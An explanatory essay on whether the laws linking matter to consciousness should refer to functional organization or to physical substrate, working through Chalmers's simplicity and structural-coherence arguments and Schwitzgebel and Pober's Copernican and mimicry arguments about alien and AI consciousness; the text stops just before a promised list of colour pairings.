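# Should the laws linking matter to consciousness mention organization or substrate? The arguments from simplicity and structural coherence

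## What psychophysical laws are and what they might mention

A psychophysical law is a law of nature that specifies which experiences accompany which physical states. Such laws are most central to naturalistic dualism, the view that experience depends on the physical through laws of nature but does not reduce to it. The philosopher David Chalmers named this view and defended it at book length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

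Anyone who accepts the view has to decide what goes on the physical side of the laws. One candidate is functional organization, the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Another is the substrate, the material or physical quantity that carries the pattern, such as neurons, silicon or an electromagnetic field. Chalmers favours organization. He argues that any further physical condition, which he calls an X-factor, only complicates the laws. He also points to what he calls structural coherence, a close match between the structure of experience and the structure of the information a subject can use. One reply is that physics already has laws about specific quantities such as mass and charge, so a law about a specific substrate would not be odd.

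### Experience, and why it might need laws of its own

"Experience" here means what a state is like for whoever is in it. Brie Gertler's handbook chapter *Dualism* gives as examples a tickle in the toe, the taste of a lemon drop and the smell of brewing coffee. Each has a feel, and a person knows that feel by having it. Experience in this sense differs from what the brain does. Brown's *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness* uses the example of seeing a tomato. A scientist may explain how light from the tomato reaches the eye, how the brain responds, and why the viewer calls it a tomato and groups it with fire trucks. None of that seems to explain what seeing red is like, or why it is like anything.

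Naturalistic dualists conclude that the physical facts do not logically settle the facts about experience. Gertler describes physical science as explaining things by structure and dynamics, or how the parts of a thing fit together and act on one another. The facts about water molecules and their bonds, for example, fully explain why an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass while lukewarm water takes the shape of the glass. Dualists find no such explanation for experience. Chalmers sees no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience, and infers that the physical facts alone do not guarantee that anyone is conscious. Some physicalists deny that zombies are really conceivable. Others grant that they are, but deny that anything follows about what is possible. Gertler points out that the dualist's inference assumes that physical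 facts never necessitate other facts in a way that nobody could work out.

This does not mean that zombies could exist in the actual world. Chalmers separates logical possibility from natural possibility, which is possibility under the actual laws of nature. A plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface could fly upward without contradiction, but the laws of nature rule it out. He holds that they also rule out a physical copy of a conscious person that has no experience. In Gertler's deliberately fanciful comparison, lighting candles and reciting certain words always summons a ghost. The link is lawful, but the ghost is still not physical.

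On this view, psychophysical laws add to the laws of physics without changing them. Physics governs how brains behave, and the psychophysical laws determine what experience goes with that behaviour. Chalmers wants the simplest laws from which every entry of the form "brain state X produces conscious state Y" would follow, because a vast list of such entries would not be a satisfactory theory. He hopes the basic laws will be short enough to print on a T-shirt.

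### Awareness

In ordinary speech, "consciousness" and "awareness" are almost interchangeable. Chalmers uses "awareness" in a narrower, purely functional sense to mean the direct availability of information for global control. A subject is aware of some information when it can use that information directly to guide a wide range of behaviour, including speech if it can speak. His first definition required verbal report, but he loosened it so that animals without language could count as aware.

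Chalmers applies this definition to two cases. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing a light in part of their visual field. Yet if an experimenter forces them to choose between red and green, they answer correctly far more often than not. The information is in the brain but affects their behaviour only when they are prompted, so it is not directly available and they are not aware of the light in the relevant sense. In the second case, someone suddenly notices that a drill has been running in the background for some time. Chalmers counts that person as aware of the noise all along, because the information was available for use even when they weren't using it.

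Calling a system aware in this sense leaves open whether it has experience. An observer could in principle establish that a system is aware by tracing how information flows through it, and a zombie would have as much awareness as anyone. Whether experience always accompanies awareness is a further question, and a dualist has to answer it with a psychophysical law.

### Functional organization: one circuit, two materials

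Awareness is one thing a system's organization can bring about. Chalmers defines a functional organization by the number of abstract components, the number of possible states for each, and a set of dependencies. The dependencies determine each component's next state from the earlier states of all the components and the inputs, and determine the outputs from the components' states. The definition leaves everything else about the components open.

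A toy circuit makes this concrete. It has three components, A, B and C, and each can be on (1) or off (0). It has one input and one output. At every step A copies the input. B comes on if A was on and C was off. C copies what B was doing a step earlier, and the output copies C in the same way. Here is the full set of dependencies:

| A, B, C now | A next | B next | C next | Output next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
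| 0, 0, 0 | same as input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | same as input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | same as input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | same as input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | same as input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | same as input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | same as input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | same as input | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The device can be built from three idealized neurons. "On" means that a cell fires within a given ten-millisecond window, and "off" means that it doesn't. A excites B, B excites C, and C inhibits B strongly enough to silence it. The device can also be built from three memory cells on a silicon chip. "On" is then a high voltage and "off" a low one, a clock updates the cells together, and a logic gate sets B high only when A was high and C was low. The first device works by chemistry and the second by electronics, and the chip may run a million times faster. The table is true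 of both, so both realize the same organization. If the input stays on, each device settles into the same cycle of four patterns (100, 110, 111, 101), and its output alternates between two steps on and two steps off.

Three of the eight rows never occur in that run. They still matter, because Chalmers requires the dependencies to be reliable, which means they have to cover what would happen as well as what does. A third device that played back a recording of the neurons' states would go through the right sequence while the input stayed on. But it would not realize the organization, because its B would not depend on its A and C. If someone set C by hand, the recording would keep playing as before.

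The table for a brain is enormous. Chalmers supposes a system of a billion parts with ten states each, which gives 10 to the power of a billion patterns of the whole system, each of which must be followed by a specific next pattern. He uses this number to argue that something like the Bolivian economy is unlikely to share a brain's organization by accident.

Any real system has organization at many levels of detail. One could describe a brain as two interacting hemispheres, but a very simple device could fit that description without behaving anything like a person. Chalmers therefore works with *fine-grained* functional organization, which is organization described in enough detail to determine what the system can do. He usually illustrates this with the level of single neurons, but he allows that a higher level might be enough or a lower one necessary.

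Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their fine-grained organization and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Twins may have brains organized in the same way, but they are not isomorphs while one is awake and the other is asleep, because their brains are then in different states.

Chalmers's central claim here is the principle of organizational invariance: any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. It makes no difference whether the parts are neurons, chips, the people of China linked by radio, or beer cans and ping-pong balls. The principle concerns natural possibility, meaning what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that there is no contradiction in a silicon system that has the same organization as a conscious brain but lacks experience. He thus differs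 from functionalists who hold that being conscious *is* having the right organization, and he calls his own position nonreductive functionalism. His position does not imply that anyone will ever be able to build a silicon system with a brain's organization.

### Fundamental and nonbasic laws

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers classes organizational invariance and structural coherence as nonbasic laws, which are higher-level regularities that follow from deeper laws. Brown instead lists both principles among Chalmers's speculations about what the fundamental laws, those that follow from no deeper law, might look like.

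Chalmers expects the study of consciousness to develop as the study of heat did, starting with high-level laws and reaching the basic ones later. Thermodynamics describes large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure. It was useful well before physicists had statistical mechanics, which explains its regularities by the motions of enormous numbers of molecules. High-level laws of consciousness would also narrow the search for basic ones, since a proposed basic law would be less credible if it failed to yield them.

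Chalmers has several reasons for ranking these two principles below basic laws. Awareness is a high-level concept without precise boundaries, and the principle linking it to experience may have exceptions. Organizational invariance is more exact, but he thinks it would be strange for nature to have basic laws about arrangements as complicated as a brain's. The two principles also don't settle how simple an organization can become before experience disappears, or why a given experience has its particular quality.

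He suggests a law about information for the basic level, though he warns many times that he may be wrong. By information he means differences in a physical state that affect what happens further along a causal pathway. For example, a light switch has countless possible positions, but it counts as having two states because its position only affects whether the lamp is on or off.

Given this distinction, a critic who objects that the functional organization of a human brain is too intricate to appear in a basic law of nature is agreeing with Chalmers. The disagreement is over what the deeper laws would have to be like, and whether they would make organization sufficient for experience or tie experience to something more specific.

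### Three forms a law could take

Let O be the fine-grained organization of a person's brain at the moment of tasting lemon, and E the experience of tasting it. S is a kind of material, such as living neurons, and Q is a physical quantity, or a particular configuration of one. The rival laws then look like this:

- Organization O gives experience E.
- Organization O in substrate S gives experience E.
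- Physical quantity Q gives experience E.

Only "O gives E" is an organization-keyed law. The other two are substrate-keyed, because their physical side refers to a material or a quantity. All three give the same result for a living human brain, which has the organization, consists of neurons and, if the last law is true, contains Q. They differ in what they imply about a silicon isomorph of that brain.

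If the law is that O gives E, then organizational invariance holds in this case. The isomorph has O, which is sufficient for E, so it tastes lemon exactly as the person does.

If the law is that O in S gives E, and S is living neurons, the law does not cover the silicon isomorph. To imply that the isomorph has no experience, the law would have to be that O gives rise to experience only in neurons. In that case, the isomorph talks about lemons just as the person does but tastes nothing, a possibility philosophers call absent qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Without the word "only", there could be a companion law on which O in silicon gives a different experience, so that the isomorph has a blue experience where the person has a red one. Philosophers call this inverted qualia. Chalmers finds both positions among those who reject invariance, though the substrate determines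 whether experience occurs at all in the first and what it is like in the second.

If the law is that Q gives E, it does not mention organization, so knowing that two systems are isomorphs does not by itself settle whether they share an experience. Suppose Q is a certain configuration of the electromagnetic field. Neurons and chips both produce electromagnetic fields, but two isomorphs can have very different fields, so we would have to find out whether a silicon isomorph of the brain has Q. An object with Q would also have E even if it had none of the brain's organization.

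The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that the physical basis of experience is quantum collapse in microtubules, protein structures in the skeleton of a neuron. This basis includes both a process and a location, so a silicon chip, which has no microtubules, would lack it. Chalmers objects that such a theory would not make it any less mysterious why the process comes with experience. He allows that consciousness may go with certain fundamental physical properties or configurations of them, but he thinks a separate psychophysical law would still have to link the two.

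A law about a quantity Q conflicts with organizational invariance only if functional isomorphs can differ in Q. If every functional isomorph of a conscious brain had to have the same Q, "Q gives E" could be the fundamental law and "O gives E" a nonbasic law that follows from it, much as the laws of heat follow from the motions of molecules.

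## The argument that organization-keyed laws are simpler

The rival laws disagree about silicon isomorphs of a conscious brain, but nobody has built one, and nobody could check directly whether it had experiences. Chalmers therefore starts from the one case a person can observe directly, their own, and relies on simplicity to reach a law that covers all other cases. In *The Conscious Mind* he puts the argument in terms of awareness, which he defines functionally. Functional isomorphs have the same awareness, so if awareness is enough for consciousness, a silicon isomorph of a conscious brain is conscious too.

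The argument runs as follows:

1. In a person's own case, experience and awareness go together. Someone who sees a red book on a table can use information about the book directly, to describe it or point to it. Someone who can use information in this way generally has an experience to match.
2. The match is too regular and too detailed to be a coincidence, so some law lies behind it.
3. Awareness is necessary for consciousness. Nobody has evidence of an experience without awareness, and the simplest assumption is that there aren't any.
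4. Any deeper law must therefore yield a principle of the form "awareness plus something gives rise to consciousness". The extra something is the X-factor, and it may turn out to be nothing at all.
5. An X-factor would complicate the laws without explaining anything. So there is no X-factor, and awareness is sufficient.

### From one case to a law

Chalmers takes his method from physics. Physicists record where objects were and how fast they were moving, then look for laws, as simple and powerful as possible, from which that record follows. The basic laws they have found are remarkably simple, and Chalmers expects the basic laws of consciousness to be simple too. His T-shirt standard is based on this expectation.

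The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the data. Here the data are what a person knows about their own experiences and the physical processes that go with them. Many theories fit these data. Perhaps only one person is conscious, or everything is, or only things with a certain biochemistry, or perhaps people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. Chalmers, writing in 1995, points out that this situation is common in science. The theory that the world began fifty years ago, complete with fossils and false memories, fits the fossils as well as the theory of evolution does, but nobody accepts it.

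Chalmers objects that solipsism, the theory that only one person is conscious, is arbitrary, because nothing explains why that person should be the one. He adds that it makes nature uneven, because an exact physical duplicate of that person somewhere else would have no experience. He assumes that fundamental laws are the same throughout space and time, and that experience depends only on an organism's internal physical state. He also uses these assumptions to answer the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know that other people have experiences. A person finds regularities in their own case, adopts the simplest uniform law that explains them, and applies it to everyone else. Chalmers thinks this is about as good a solution as we are going to get.

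A biological law meets these standards equally well. A law on which awareness gives rise to consciousness only in living neurons is still the same everywhere. It implies that every physical duplicate of a conscious person is conscious, and so are other people, dogs and mice. Someone could accept all of Chalmers's arguments about solipsism and other minds and still doubt that silicon systems can be conscious.

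Chalmers also assumes that arbitrary factors, such as how molecules are distributed within a neuron, are unlikely to affect experience unless they affect how the neuron functions. This is plausible, but it is close to the conclusion he is arguing for. Defenders of substrate-keyed laws think that some physical details matter to experience apart from their effect on functioning, so he can't treat the assumption as common ground.

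### Whether awareness is necessary

The claim that awareness is necessary for consciousness rests only on parsimony, a general preference for not believing in more than one needs to. Chalmers grants that if a static electron had an inner life as rich as Proust's, nobody would ever know. A lack of evidence usually counts against something because the evidence would have turned up if the thing were there. An electron's experiences would leave no trace, so the lack of evidence for them doesn't count against them.

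Later in the book, Chalmers uses simplicity to argue in the other direction. He considers a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or neither. He sees no obvious point on the scale from people through mice and fish to slugs where experience would stop, and any particular cut-off would look arbitrary. He suggests that even a thermostat may have some extremely simple experience, since a theory with no cut-off is simpler in that respect. But a thermostat isn't aware in any clear sense, and Chalmers allows that awareness becomes too indeterminate to be a useful notion in very simple systems. He also considers whether a person's "unconscious" brain processes come with experiences that belong to some other subject.

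He doesn't commit himself to any of this, and he is much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of conscious thermostats. Still, a preference for positing fewer conscious things supports the claim that awareness is necessary for consciousness, while a preference for simpler laws supports the claim that awareness is sufficient. The preference for simpler laws also gives some support to the idea that thermostats have experiences.

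The necessity claim matters because it gives the candidate laws the form "awareness plus something". Take a law on which a physical quantity Q gives rise to experience E. If Q is present in a human brain exactly when the person is aware, this law explains the correlation that each of us finds in our own case. It also implies that awareness plus Q gives rise to consciousness, but only because Q would do so by itself. Q is the law's whole condition rather than an extra clause, so deleting it would leave no law.

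The complaint that an X-factor adds a needless clause therefore works best against the law "organization O in substrate S gives experience E", because we can delete "in substrate S" and still have a law. To show that "O gives E" is simpler than "Q gives E", Chalmers would need to compare two laws about different things, and the result would depend on how he measured simplicity.

### Absurd and serious X-factors

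An X-factor could be any property that a person has now and, preferably, has had throughout life. Chalmers offers three absurd examples: awareness might give rise to consciousness only in Australians, only within a hundred million miles of a star, or only in David Chalmers. All three fit his evidence, because he is Australian, lives about 93 million miles from the Sun, and is David Chalmers.

He rejects them because they are arbitrary and explain nothing about consciousness. Awareness at least helps to explain why people judge that they are in pain or seeing red. These judgments are closely tied to experience, which gives some reason to expect that awareness is too.

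Chalmers then turns to conditions that people have seriously proposed, and calls them equally arbitrary. One is that the system must have cell-based biology, or more narrowly human neurophysiology. Another is that its parts must not themselves be little people, which would rule out the population of China acting out the organization of a brain. The biological condition is still under discussion. Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that the question of whether consciousness requires biology is well suited to guide research on whether AI systems could be conscious.

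"Equally" is too strong, as we can see by asking what each condition would imply about copies of a conscious person.

| Condition added to awareness | Is every physical duplicate of a conscious person conscious? | Is every functional isomorph of a conscious person conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian nationality | No | No |
| Being within 100 million miles of a star | No | No |
| Being David Chalmers | No | No |
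| Cell-based biology | Yes | No |
| No little people as parts | Yes | No |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |

The absurd conditions all conflict with the assumption that experience depends only on a system's internal physical state. An exact copy of Chalmers could have a different passport or be drifting between the stars, but it would have to have cells. The absurd examples show that a law can fit all of a person's evidence and still be unreasonable, but not that a biological law is unreasonable for the same reason. Chalmers's only objection to including biology is that it complicates the law for no benefit.

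Chalmers makes much the same objection to a proposal from neuroscience, which links consciousness to electrical oscillations in the brain at around 40 hertz. If these oscillations accompany every conscious state in humans, someone might infer that a system without them has no experience, even if it functions perfectly well. Chalmers objects that the oscillations are of interest only because they seem to play a part in awareness. No instrument detects experience, so experimenters have to rely on signs such as their subjects' reports. If the oscillations had nothing to do with report, there would be no case for linking them to consciousness. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that experiments have already singled out the oscillations. But the subjects have neurons as well as awareness, so their reports don't show that awareness would be enough for experience without neurons.

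Chalmers compares an X-factor to a needless exception in Newton's third law, which would then say that for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction "unless the objects involved are made of gold". The exception is ridiculous partly because anyone can push on a gold bar and find that it pushes back.

A closer parallel is a physicist who has only ever handled gold and has to guess which of its regularities hold for all materials. She would be right to leave gold out of Newton's third law but wrong to leave it out of a law about tarnishing, because silver tarnishes and gold doesn't. Each person has likewise observed consciousness directly in only one nervous system. Leaving the material out of the laws of consciousness is a good bet if consciousness is like action and reaction, which work the same way in every material. The comparison can't settle whether consciousness instead depends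 on biology, as tarnishing depends on the metal.

### Why people want an X-factor

Chalmers also suggests why anyone would look for an X-factor. Many people feel that consciousness is something over and above functional organization, and he agrees. But they also tend to assume that everything is physical, so they naturally think that organization needs some physical supplement, and human biology is the obvious candidate.

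He thinks this is a mistake, because adding biology does not narrow the gap between physical facts and experience. In his view, we need a "Y-factor", something additional to the physical facts, and irreducible psychophysical laws fill that role. Once we have those laws, he argues, we have no further use for a physical X-factor.

This is a strong reply to anyone who appeals to biology hoping to avoid dualism, but a weaker one to a dualist who already accepts psychophysical laws and thinks they mention neurons. That dualist isn't using neurons to close the explanatory gap. Awareness doesn't close it either, which is why Chalmers needs a law to connect awareness with experience. If both views need a law, biology's inability to explain experience by itself is no reason to prefer a law about awareness.

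### How much the argument would establish

Chalmers calls the argument "somewhat tentative" and says it relies strongly on assumptions about simplicity. He thinks it makes a strong initial case, but he then supports the same conclusion with thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips.

One reason for caution is that the T-shirt standard applies to basic laws, and the principle connecting awareness with experience isn't basic, even on his own account. Higher-level regularities often mention particular materials. Most liquids shrink steadily as they cool, but water begins to expand below about four degrees Celsius. This exception makes the regularity less simple, but it follows from basic laws about electrons and nuclei that don't mention water. A clause about neurons in a higher-level law of consciousness could likewise follow from basic laws that don't mention neurons.

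Chalmers argues that an X-factor would make the *fundamental* laws more complex than they need to be. To show this, he would have to compare candidate fundamental laws with and without a physical condition, but he admits that we don't yet have even one set of laws that would account for the regularities in our own case. So the argument gives us a reason to expect the fundamental laws to be simple, and a weaker reason to expect that a high-level law with a biological clause is false.

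The conclusion is also narrower than organizational invariance, although Chalmers takes the argument to support a version of that principle. If awareness is sufficient for consciousness, then a silicon isomorph of someone tasting lemon has some experience, but it doesn't follow that the experience is the taste of lemon. The material might still affect what the experience is like, as in cases of inverted qualia. To rule this out, Chalmers has to apply the argument again to the laws that determine what an experience is like, and object that mentioning the material needlessly complicates those laws too.

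### The argument that we would be suspiciously lucky

A related argument concerns how likely it is that our kind of body is the right kind for consciousness. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) start from the Copernican principle in cosmology, the working assumption that we don't occupy a special position in the universe. They propose a similar assumption about consciousness.

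Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument applies to beings they call behaviourally sophisticated, meaning capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define these abilities by outward behaviour alone, so the definition doesn't presuppose consciousness or any particular kind of brain. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, which is about once for every billion galaxies, and they think the true number is probably much higher. If only human beings and perhaps a few others of all these species had any experience, we would be "suspiciously, inexplicably lucky", and they think we shouldn't assume such luck without evidence.

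One objection is that everyone is special in some way. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that any particular five-card poker hand is improbable, but a royal flush is striking in a way that a random hand is not. They think being conscious when one's equals are not would be striking in the same way.

Another objection is that the result depends on which group we compare ourselves with. Among things that contain carbon, for example, we are unusual in being conscious, because the group includes lumps of coal. They answer that we already have good reason to think coal isn't conscious, and that the Copernican assumption holds only where we lack such knowledge. Evidence could also overturn the assumption, since a well-supported theory might one day imply that we were lucky to have neurons like ours.

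So far, this gives us reason to think only that conscious species are not very rare. If one in ten sophisticated species were conscious, we wouldn't need extraordinary luck to belong to one of them. To justify attributing consciousness by default to *any* sophisticated alien, Schwitzgebel and Pober appeal to simplicity and symmetry. They argue that if some of these species lack consciousness, that shouldn't be an arbitrary fact, and we should expect some striking difference between them and the conscious ones, such as an inability to learn flexibly. This is close to Chalmers's complaint about arbitrary X-factors, and someone who holds a substrate-keyed law can give a similar reply, that the substrate *is* the important difference.

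Pober and Schwitzgebel take up substrate directly in a companion paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. They assume physicalism, meaning that all conscious beings are fundamentally composed of matter, rather than Chalmers's dualism. They argue that sophisticated life elsewhere probably has a variety of chemistries. It might use different amino acids or, where sulfuric acid takes the place of water, molecules with a carbon backbone and many silicon atoms attached. They think that if a fifth of a thousand such species are conscious, it is unlikely that all two hundred share our chemistry.

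One of their reasons is that a nonconscious species should have some important functional deficit, and they see no grounds for thinking that every chemistry except ours would produce one. But expecting such a deficit already assumes that consciousness goes with function, which a defender of a substrate-keyed law denies. Their other reason is that we should not assume without evidence that our own substrate is special, which is a fair starting point but only sets a default.

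Even if the argument succeeds, it supports something weaker than organizational invariance. It would count against a law restricted to the chemistry of life on Earth, but not against a law with some broader physical condition that many alien chemistries met and silicon chips did not. Pober and Schwitzgebel claim that consciousness of some kind can occur in substantially different materials, but they allow that humanlike consciousness may require something very like a human brain.

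### Why they do not extend it to every machine

Schwitzgebel and Pober withhold the default from many robots and AI systems because of mimicry. Their example is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to resemble the toxic monarch because predators avoid monarchs. The wing pattern is a good sign of poison on a monarch but not on a viceroy, because predators' reactions explain the viceroy's pattern whether or not it is toxic. Similarly, a person who says "hello" usually intends to greet someone, but a toy that plays the word when a child turns it on does so because its designers knew how children would hear it.

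They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mimics in this sense. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model so that its text resembles human writing, for the benefit of human readers. We would therefore expect the model to produce humanlike text whether or not it had experiences, so the text by itself is not good evidence that it does. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that anyone who thinks a mimic is conscious needs some further argument. They don't conclude that such systems lack consciousness, since a mimic can have the feature it seems to have.

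This exception has limits. Later stages of training can reward a model for correct answers or for reaching a goal, which makes it less of a pure mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that the argument would no longer apply to models trained mainly through direct engagement with the world. They also would not expect an alien civilization's robotic probe to be a mimic, but they would apply the exception to a biological alien that was a mimic of this kind. The exception therefore concerns how a system came to have its outward features and what we may infer from them, so it does not support a law that mentions neurons. Schwitzgebel and Pober find it highly plausible that if a robot and an alien are identical in everything that matters to consciousness, either both are conscious or neither is.

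Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about silicon chips. Pober holds that we should assume a material can't support consciousness until we have some reason to think it can, and he doesn't think their argument supplies one for current computer chips. Schwitzgebel holds that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own substrate, we have no good reason to draw the line at any other particular place, provided the material can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Chalmers's argument fits much better with Schwitzgebel's default. If we start from Pober's, a law that leaves out the material is a bold claim, because it implies that every material that can carry the right organization can support consciousness, and we have direct evidence of this for only one.

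## The argument from the match between experience and awareness

The argument from simplicity requires only that experience and awareness occur together. Chalmers thinks that they also match in detail. Experience has structure. For example, one patch of colour lies to the left of another, orange looks more like red than like blue, and one pain is worse than another. He argues that the information a person can use has a corresponding structure.

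He calls this correspondence the principle of structural coherence: the structure of experience and the structure of awareness mirror each other. In a person's own case the match seems to him "too specific to be an accident", so he infers that some law produces it. The simplest such law has the structure of awareness on its physical side and holds for any system, anywhere in space and time. Awareness is a functional notion, so this law would mention organization.

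### What has to match what

Chalmers infers the match from what people can do, not from comparing experiences with brain scans. Someone looking at a small yellow patch beside a large red one can describe the arrangement, point to the yellow patch or trace its edge with a finger. They can do this only if their brain holds the information in a form that can guide speech and movement. So every detail of experience that a person can report or act on has a counterpart in awareness. This reasoning works whether the brain stores the layout as something like a map or in some quite different way. Whether people also have experiences they can't report is a separate dispute.

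The inference from awareness back to experience was harder to establish, because Chalmers's first definition of awareness included a great deal of standing knowledge. A person can know all day that their bicycle is downstairs without having any experience of it. Chalmers therefore restricted awareness to *directly* available information, which excludes facts that a person first has to call to mind.

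So awareness always comes with experience partly because he defined awareness that way. He is open about this, and describes the project as a search for the functional state that best correlates with experience. But the restriction only affects which information counts. The definition doesn't require colours to vary in three ways, or the visual field to have the layout it has, so the choice of definition doesn't fully explain why the two structures match.

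Awareness in this sense is also different from belief. Two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. In an example Chalmers borrows from the philosopher Fred Dretske, someone briefly holds up seven fingers, and an onlooker with no time to count sees seven but believes there are eight. The experience matches the information that perception supplies before the person reaches a judgment. This is also true of hallucinations. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his perceptual system still represents one.

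### Colour, space and intensity

Chalmers works out the example of colour most fully. Any colour a person sees resembles some of the colours they might have seen instead and differs from others. If we arrange all the colours so that similar ones lie close together, they fill a three-dimensional space. We can describe this space with a red–green axis, a yellow–blue axis and a black–white axis. A shade of orange would then be somewhat red on the first, somewhat yellow on the second and fairly light on the third. Other axes would describe the same space equally well, but there are always three.

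The visual system also analyses light along three axes. Light can vary in far more than three ways, because it can be stronger or weaker at every wavelength. But most people have three kinds of cone cell, and everything they can tell about a light's colour depends on how those three kinds respond. Two lights with very different mixtures of wavelengths look the same if each kind of cone responds equally to both. Later stages of vision recombine the responses, and the person can use the result to pick out a ripe tomato or call something orange.

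Experienced colour has as many dimensions as the colour information a person can use, and far fewer than the light itself has. The match also covers the relations between colours. If scarlet looks more like orange than like turquoise, the visual system represents scarlet as closer to orange. Neuroscientists have begun to measure such colour spaces in the brain.

The layout of the visual field is another case. People see edges, stripes and squares, and they see some objects behind others. Chalmers argues that an observer who knew everything about a person's visual processing could in principle reconstruct this layout without access to the experience. The observer could also work out how sharp each region looks, because the underlying representations lose detail from the centre to the edges, as the experience does.

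Chalmers suggests that the intensity of an experience corresponds to how far the underlying representation tends to take over later processes. A person who is mildly annoyed about a late train can still read a book on the platform, whereas someone in a rage can think of little else. This correspondence is less secure than the one for colour, because there is no measure of how intense an emotion feels apart from what people say and do. It is also only a tendency, since someone may hide an intense grief and carry on with their work.

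The general idea long predates Chalmers's work. He cites axioms that the psychologist Georg Elias Müller published in 1896. According to Müller, similar sensations go with similar bodily processes, and a sensation that can vary in *n* directions depends on a process that can also vary in *n* directions. For colour, *n* is three. Chalmers regards these axioms as more or less consequences of his own principle. But Müller's axioms are about a *material process*, and someone could accept them all while believing that the process has to take place in living nerve tissue.

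### What the principle allows people to infer

Structural coherence is also useful outside the debate over fundamental laws, because it lets people draw conclusions about experience from facts about brains. For example, neuroscientists can study how the auditory system represents musical chords and explain why it treats some of them as similar. That explains part of the structure of awareness. If we assume that experience has the same structure, we have also indirectly explained why those chords sound alike.

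This kind of explanation covers the features of experience that people can communicate. The neuroscientists Crick and Koch (2003) note that people can say whether two shades of red look the same or different, but cannot convey exactly what their own experience of red is like.

Robert Van Gulick suggested that the match between colour experience and visual processing closes the gap between physical facts and experience. Austen Clark wrote a book arguing that relations of similarity and difference completely explain sensory qualities. Chalmers thinks both claims are too strong. Facts about the visual system explain why colour awareness has three dimensions, but not why any experience goes with it. The explanation extends to experience only if we assume structural coherence, which Chalmers considers a further law.

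The principle also partly answers a question that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, about what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. Researchers can find out which echoes a bat can tell apart, how it groups them and which differences matter most to its behaviour. If bats are conscious, structural coherence implies that their experiences have similar groupings and differences. Chalmers admits that we still wouldn't know what an echo feels like to a bat, or whether it is anything like our experience of sound or sight, but he thinks we would have learned quite a bit.

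The inference about bats doesn't require a law that ignores what a system is made of. Bats have neurons, so someone who thinks only neurons can support experience can make the same inference. They would disagree with Chalmers about a robot with a bat's organization.

### Neural correlates and the 40-hertz oscillations

Researchers also rely on some principle of this kind when they look for the neural correlates of consciousness. Crick and Koch define a correlate as the smallest set of neural events that gives rise to a specific aspect of a conscious perception. Experimenters usually rely on reports from human subjects, but they may train a monkey to press a bar or move its eyes when it sees something move, and take a reliable response as a sign of visual experience.

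Chalmers argues that these signs are all signs of awareness, and that the search therefore has two steps. Researchers first assume that experience goes with awareness. They then find which physical process, N, makes information available for control in a given species, and conclude that N is a correlate of consciousness in that species. He interprets several well-known proposals this way. The psychologist Bernard Baars, for example, links consciousness to a "global workspace", a system that makes information available throughout the mind. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet links it to neural activity that lasts long enough, typically about half a second, and longer-lasting activity may have more widespread effects.

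The 40-hertz oscillations fit the same pattern. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion, and the brain has to treat all three as features of one object. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) proposed that attention briefly binds these neurons together by making them fire roughly in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second, and that these oscillations then activate a short-term working memory. Chalmers thinks this last step makes the proposal plausible, because working memory keeps information available for use.

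He therefore warns against treating the oscillations as the basis of experience even where they don't contribute to awareness. We have no reason to think that 40-hertz oscillations in a test tube would produce experience. Similarly, oscillations in an anaesthetized patient are evidence of experience only to the extent that they are evidence of some sort of awareness.

The proposal's later history supports some of this caution. By 2003, Crick and Koch listed synchronized firing as only one of several things that might distinguish conscious activity. Others were a sustained high rate of firing, firing in bursts, and the activity of special types of neuron, such as those that send signals to the front of the brain. Chalmers's method allows researchers to replace one candidate with another without giving up the link between experience and awareness.

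Chalmers holds that experimental data can never support a conclusion that contradicts the principle used to interpret them. If so, the data can't confirm that principle either. Its support has to come from the match between experience and awareness that people find in their own case, and from judgments about which laws are plausible.

Structural coherence also suggests a stricter test for neural correlates. Fink, Lyre and Kob (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that neural activity counts as the proper correlate of a range of experiences only if it preserves the structure of that range. An oscillation that occurred whenever someone saw a colour, but was identical for red and green, would fail this test, though it might still be a reliable statistical sign of seeing colour. However, the test concerns the structure of neural activity, so it again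 leaves open whether a different material would do.

### Five hues and 120 pairings

A small calculation shows how much structural coherence rules out and how much it leaves open. Suppose five hues form a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with purple next to red. On the side of awareness, the visual system has one state for each hue and represents neighbouring hues as similar. There are also five colour experiences, and neighbouring ones feel similar. A psychophysical law has to pair each state with a different experience.

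The first state can go with any of five experiences, the second with any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings. Suppose that neighbouring states must go with neighbouring experiences. The red state can still go with any of the five, but the yellow state can then go only with one of the two experiences next to red's. Those two choices fix the rest, because the remaining states must continue around the circle in the same direction. This leaves 5 × 2 = 10 pairings, so structure excludes the other 110.

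Here are four of the 120:

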